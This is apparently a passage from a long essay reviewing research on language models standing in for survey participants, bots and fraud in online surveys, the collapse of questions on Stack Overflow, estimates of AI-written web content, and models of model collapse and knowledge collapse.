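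In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that models tend to portray a group as outsiders imagine it, and that they flatten it by making its members too alike. One likely reason is that people rarely mention their own identity when writing about something else. A blind woman who posts a recipe doesn't usually say she is blind, so much of the text containing the word "blind" is by people describing others. A model told to answer as a blind person may then resemble the sighted players in Collins's imitation games, who seldom fooled blind judges.

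Better models may not fix this if they learn from the same kind of text. Wang and colleagues are also concerned that prompting a model with an identity treats that identity as determining what a person thinks, which would be a problem even if the answers were accurate. The woman with the recipe may have opinions about the ridge that come from twenty years of climbing and have nothing to do with her eyesight.

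### Pilot studies and people who are hard to reach

Psychologists have long worried that they study too narrow a range of people, often students in rich Western countries. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri argue that simulated participants would make this problem worse, even though a researcher can create a Bolivian farmer as easily as an American student. Researchers would keep using the same narrow methods while believing that their findings hold for more people than they do. A simulated farmer can only answer the questions the researcher thought of, whereas a real one might say that the task makes no sense.

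*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls this critique "correct but incomplete" because it doesn't distinguish models that replace participants from models that help researchers study a wider range of real people. A model that conducts interviews, as in Park and colleagues' study, can help researchers hear from more people. That seems right, but Crockett and Messeri are criticizing a different use of the technology.

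Defenders of simulated participants often recommend them for pilot studies. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that has simulated participants answer draft questions, then examines the reasoning the model produces to see whether different groups might interpret a question differently. If the park asked how "exposed" visitors felt on the ridge, the system might reveal that some would take the word to mean sunburn. The model doesn't have to be right about how many people would read it that way, because the staff can fix the question and then ask real visitors. A false alarm takes them a few minutes to check, but a problem the model misses will still reach the real survey.

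The case for simulating people who are hard to reach is much weaker. A substitute for asking them would be the most useful, but models often have the least information about them, and the evidence from Ratto and Pew suggests that errors are larger for several disadvantaged or minority groups. A researcher can't measure the error for a new group without asking some of its members.

The Pew Research Center also has an objection that doesn't depend on accuracy. It accepts that AI may one day imitate people's answers better, but says the point of polling is that "we ask real people about their views". This objection matters little if the aim is only to forecast an election, but it matters more if a government is deciding whether to close a clinic. The clinic's patients may want to be asked, and may change their minds for reasons that don't appear in any earlier survey.

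### When programs take the survey

Researchers who survey people online may unintentionally collect simulated answers. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that took online surveys by itself and gave coherent, plausible answers. According to the abstract, it passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

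That shows what a program can do, but not how many programs are doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think Westwood overstates the threat and treats several different risks as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots in online survey data so far. Rothschild's group and the study's team both include employees of Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online research, but an outside specialist called the study rigorous.

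Human fraud was already common in online surveys. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money, and says that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English. These people would pass any test that only separates humans from machines, as would the man paid to praise hotel rooms he has never slept in.

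Real participants also use chatbots to write their answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared generated answers with ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and found the generated ones more uniform and more positive, especially when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. A participant may fully agree with such an answer, but the researcher loses the complaint or odd detail the participant would have written unaided.

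Checking survey respondents' identities is hard. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening respondents and found that matching them to voter records made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people. Making cheating unprofitable may work better. Pew estimates that someone running five automated accounts on surveys that anyone can join might earn $30,000 a month. Pew chooses its own panel members at random and gives each a single account and fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat there would earn about $22.

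## Does generated text reduce the supply of first-hand reports?

Pew can keep real people answering its surveys by choosing them at random and paying them, but a walker who posts that a footbridge is down does so unpaid. She posts because someone on a forum asked, or because other people's reports have helped her before.

Generated text could reduce the supply of first-hand reports that language models learn from. A model might learn about a valley from reports that walkers posted for free on a forum. If walkers then ask the model instead, the forum gets fewer questions and fewer people write answers. The next model has to learn from older reports, or from articles that an earlier model wrote. Any of these steps could fail. For example, walkers might go on posting because they enjoy it, or developers might keep generated articles out of the training text.

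### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

The best evidence on sharing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Many answers are first-hand reports of a sort, written by someone who met the same error and got past it, though others only explain the manual. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database.

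| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

Questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25%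 relative to the other four. The researchers treat this as a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too.

Their data stop in mid-2023, so they don't show how much of the later fall ChatGPT caused. Before ChatGPT, the site had about 60,000 posts a week, and that number was falling by about 7,000 each year. As a rough estimate, if that trend had continued, the site would still have about half that many posts a week today. Chatbots are the obvious explanation for most of the rest of the fall. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the site's own survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. A shrinking site can also lose people because others have left, whatever made the first ones leave.

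### Which questions disappeared?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on the site declined similarly among novices and experts in the first six months, and that readers voted on the remaining posts much as before. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that newer users were the most likely to leave. These findings may both be right, because the first study counted questions and answers together while the second looked at who was asking, and an expert who mostly answers will post less once beginners stop asking.

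Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tracked questions about Python programming until late 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Subjects the site already covered heavily lost share to rarer ones. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists.

Advanced questions fell more slowly than basic ones, so their share grew, but their number still dropped sharply. If Python questions are typical of the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic ones from about 37,000 to under 300.

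Burtch and colleagues found no decline in posting on Reddit's programming forums, which they attribute to stronger social ties among members. The study covered the same technical subjects on Reddit and Stack Overflow, so it compares a sociable community with a businesslike one. It doesn't show whether places for sharing experiences outlast places for looking up facts. It also ended in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and didn't cover Reddit's forums on non-technical subjects such as hiking.

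A better reason to expect trip reports to last is that no model can describe conditions on a ridge last Sunday without information from that day. By contrast, a programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, and the same code may serve thousands of people. Burtch and colleagues found weak evidence of this difference on Stack Overflow, where the less affected subjects included some whose answers depend on a company's own systems. That advantage can't have lasted very well, though, since the whole site now gets under 1,000 questions a month. Yearly counts of trip reports and restaurant reviews would be much better evidence than data about programmers.

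### Gone, or out of sight?

Stack Overflow disputes claims that the site is dead. Its senior vice-president of community says that people are confusing a change in how programmers reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

The old answers are still there. A programmer who fixes a rare bug with a chatbot's help still has the experience of fixing it, but the only record may be a private chat. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that counts from one public site can't show whether people have stopped working problems out or now do it in chats and company wikis.

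A stranger with the same bug can't find the fix in either case. But the company that owns the chatbot may be able to learn from the conversation, so it could keep getting reports while the public supply dries up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worried about this partly because it would protect the first successful company from competitors.

### How much of the web is generated?

First-hand reports may also be harder to find among generated pages. The largest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly scans the web. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024.

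*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new pages, using monthly samples of English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By May 2025, a detector classed about 35% of the newly saved websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The share is higher among new pages than across the whole web, which still includes what people wrote before 2022.

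All these estimates depend on programs that detect AI text from its wording, and such programs make mistakes in both directions. If a detector's error rates are known, the basic correction is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI pages it catches. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the false-alarm rates using pages from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody published AI text.

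The correction makes a large difference to the estimate. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors for the Pew Research Center, but reported the share of pages flagged without correcting it. They found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages.

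Missed text probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If 33% of pages were AI-generated and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, roughly the rate Pew saw in its earliest samples, it would have to catch only 28% of the AI pages to flag 10% of all pages. The samples also differ, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The two careful studies disagree by a factor of three, which is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

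Pew Research Center's figure for pages published since ChatGPT's release is 35%, close to the figure from Dolezal and colleagues. But Pew could calculate it only from the 10 to 15% of pages that have a publication date in their code, and those pages may not be typical.

None of these figures measures how much text on the web was written without first-hand experience, since they also count first-hand accounts that a chatbot has edited.

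AI text is more common on less prominent websites, which is perhaps more worrying than how much of it there is. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which is full of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Their examples of less connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. Such people are the most likely to know something first-hand that nobody else has written down. If the breeder has a model write her page on rabbit diseases, readers may get a competent summary of other pages and miss what she noticed in her own rabbits.

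### Copies of copies

Next in the loop, models learn from generated text. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade when trained repeatedly on their own output, and called this *model collapse*. The models lose rare cases first, as Kallel and El Louadi describe.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the stream's daily depth follows a bell curve. A first model fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, using their average and their variance (how spread out they are). A second model does the same with 100 depths drawn only from the first model's curve, and so on.

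Each fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average, because the average of 100 measurements always lies closer to those measurements than the true average does. The expected variance falls by one part in 100 each time, so after 100 generations it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the original. A depth that the stream really exceeds on about one day in 44 would then appear on about one day in 2,100, if the average hadn't moved. In fact the average drifts too. And 37% is an average over many runs, a few of which stay wide. In a typical run, the variance ends at about 13%.

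Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse doesn't follow if developers keep the original data and add to it. The same example bears this out. Suppose each generation adds its 100 depths to the pile, and the next model fits its curve to the whole pile. The expected variance then becomes

(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × …

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product never falls below about 98.4%, however many generations follow. The original measurements end up as a tiny part of the accumulated data, but they have their effect early, while the dataset is still small.

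The web is much closer to the second case. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008, developers can keep using those archives, and by the estimates above, people still write most new pages. So the kind of collapse Shumailov and colleagues produced seems unlikely unless developers throw away good data.

But the calculation assumes that the stream never changes. If a flood moves the channel, the old measurements will preserve the spread of the model's depth estimates but center them on the wrong depth. Keeping the archive prevents a model from losing rare cases, but it can't supply what has happened since people stopped reporting.

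Systems that search the web can read new pages, but they have a related weakness. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds that a model's answers collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote. The paper warns that human writers could produce the same effect. Someone writing an article on the best film ever made might ask ChatGPT for a list and then write every sentence himself. A detector would classify the article as human-written, although its content is the model's answer.

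Some evidence suggests that the range of text on the web is already narrowing. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages resembled each other in meaning 33% more than other pages did. AI pages were also far more cheerful, which makes them less useful to a walker looking for complaints about a path. But factual errors were no more common in months with more AI text, although three-quarters of the Americans surveyed said they were seeing more of them.

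### Why would anyone stop looking?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how such a loop could destroy shared knowledge. The model distinguishes general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge of one person's situation. In the valley, general knowledge includes how streams behave after rain, while a walker's knowledge of her own situation includes whether she can cross here this morning. When she scouts the ford for her own crossing, she learns about both, and other people benefit from what she learns about streams.

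Then a system starts giving her good advice about her own crossing, and she sensibly scouts less. Everyone in the model is alike, so everyone scouts less, and next year's walkers inherit less general knowledge. Nobody considers this when deciding how much to scout, because one person's contribution is too small to notice.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's shared picture is closer to the truth. In simplified notation, each year's precision determines the next:

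1 / (next year's X) = 1 / (X + A) + S

A is what this year's walkers add, and S is how much the world changes in a year. When S is 0.1 and walkers add 1 every year, X settles at about 2.7. If they add half as much, it settles at 2.0, only about a quarter lower. If they add nothing, X falls towards zero.

So people could cut back a good deal without destroying the general knowledge they share. The collapse in the model also depends on knowledge of one's own situation being less useful to someone with little general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, scouting becomes less useful, so people do even less of it. If they cut their effort sharply enough when AI improves, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes. Past some point, making the AI more accurate leaves people worse off in the long run.

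This result depends on strong assumptions, including that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. That roughly fits the hikers on Mount Shasta, whose information "wasn't terrible" but who had poor mountain sense. It doesn't fit the footbridge, because even a complete novice can use the news that it is down.

The main version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting AI produce some data of its own, as a camera at the ford might. General knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero, provided the AI's data can't fully replace people's.

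Most importantly, nobody knows how sharply people cut their effort. Kallel and El Louadi note that the model does not measure this, and that people may spend the time they save on harder problems. If work on those problems produced enough shared knowledge, the mechanism would fail. The share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow is rising, which looks like such a shift, but their number is falling, so little of the extra work seems to be reaching the public.

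Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model wants the same things and that generations never overlap. Real communities include wardens who have watched the same stream for thirty years and enjoy telling strangers about it. A few such people could preserve general knowledge after most walkers had stopped scouting, although a defender of the model would presumably reply that somebody has to replace them when they retire.

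Acemoglu and colleagues suggest two remedies. Regulators could deliberately make AI advice less precise, though Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically impossible. Alternatively, people could get better at pooling what they learn, which helps in every version of the model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that AI systems that pool knowledge reliably improve learning when they are trained on local or specialised data, but that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject.

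The researcher Andrew Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" for a different process, which *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes him as calling a "progressive narrowing over time". In his account, people keep learning but switch to an easier source that mostly provides common views, and fewer of them pass on anything unusual. This hurts others, who can no longer pick up the rare views second-hand. A walker might read that most people manage a ridge comfortably and never hear from the two who froze in fear halfway along. This argument assumes less than Acemoglu's, but it does assume that people underestimate what the easier source leaves out. Walkers who know they are afraid of heights may well look for reports from people who froze.

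### Does scarcity make reports more valuable?

If first-hand reports become rare, people might pay more for them or admire their authors more, which could bring some back. So far the evidence for this is thin. Stack Overflow now sells AI developers access to its "decades of verified, technical knowledge", and Han and colleagues note that OpenAI partnered with the site in 2024. These deals show that companies will pay for old reports, but not that scarcity has raised the price. The money also goes to the company rather than to the volunteers who wrote the answers. Monthly questions on the site have fallen by another 95% since the end of 2024.

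An anthropological model by Alan Rogers gives more reason for hope. In it, people can learn about a changing world for themselves or, with less effort, copy someone else. Copying works better than learning first-hand while few people do it. As it spreads, more people copy someone whose knowledge is out of date, until copying has no advantage. Paradoxically, the population is then no better off than if everyone had learned alone, but some people always keep learning for themselves.

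*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation that added an AI system, which learned the population's average view and which people could copy. Rogers's paradox remained until the researchers let people find things out for themselves whenever a copied answer failed. A walker does this when she follows a chatbot's directions to a stream, finds no bridge and has to wade across. She now has information the model lacks. In Rogers's model, others can copy whatever a person learns, but on the web they can copy what she learned only if she posts it, and she has already waded across, so posting it doesn't help her.
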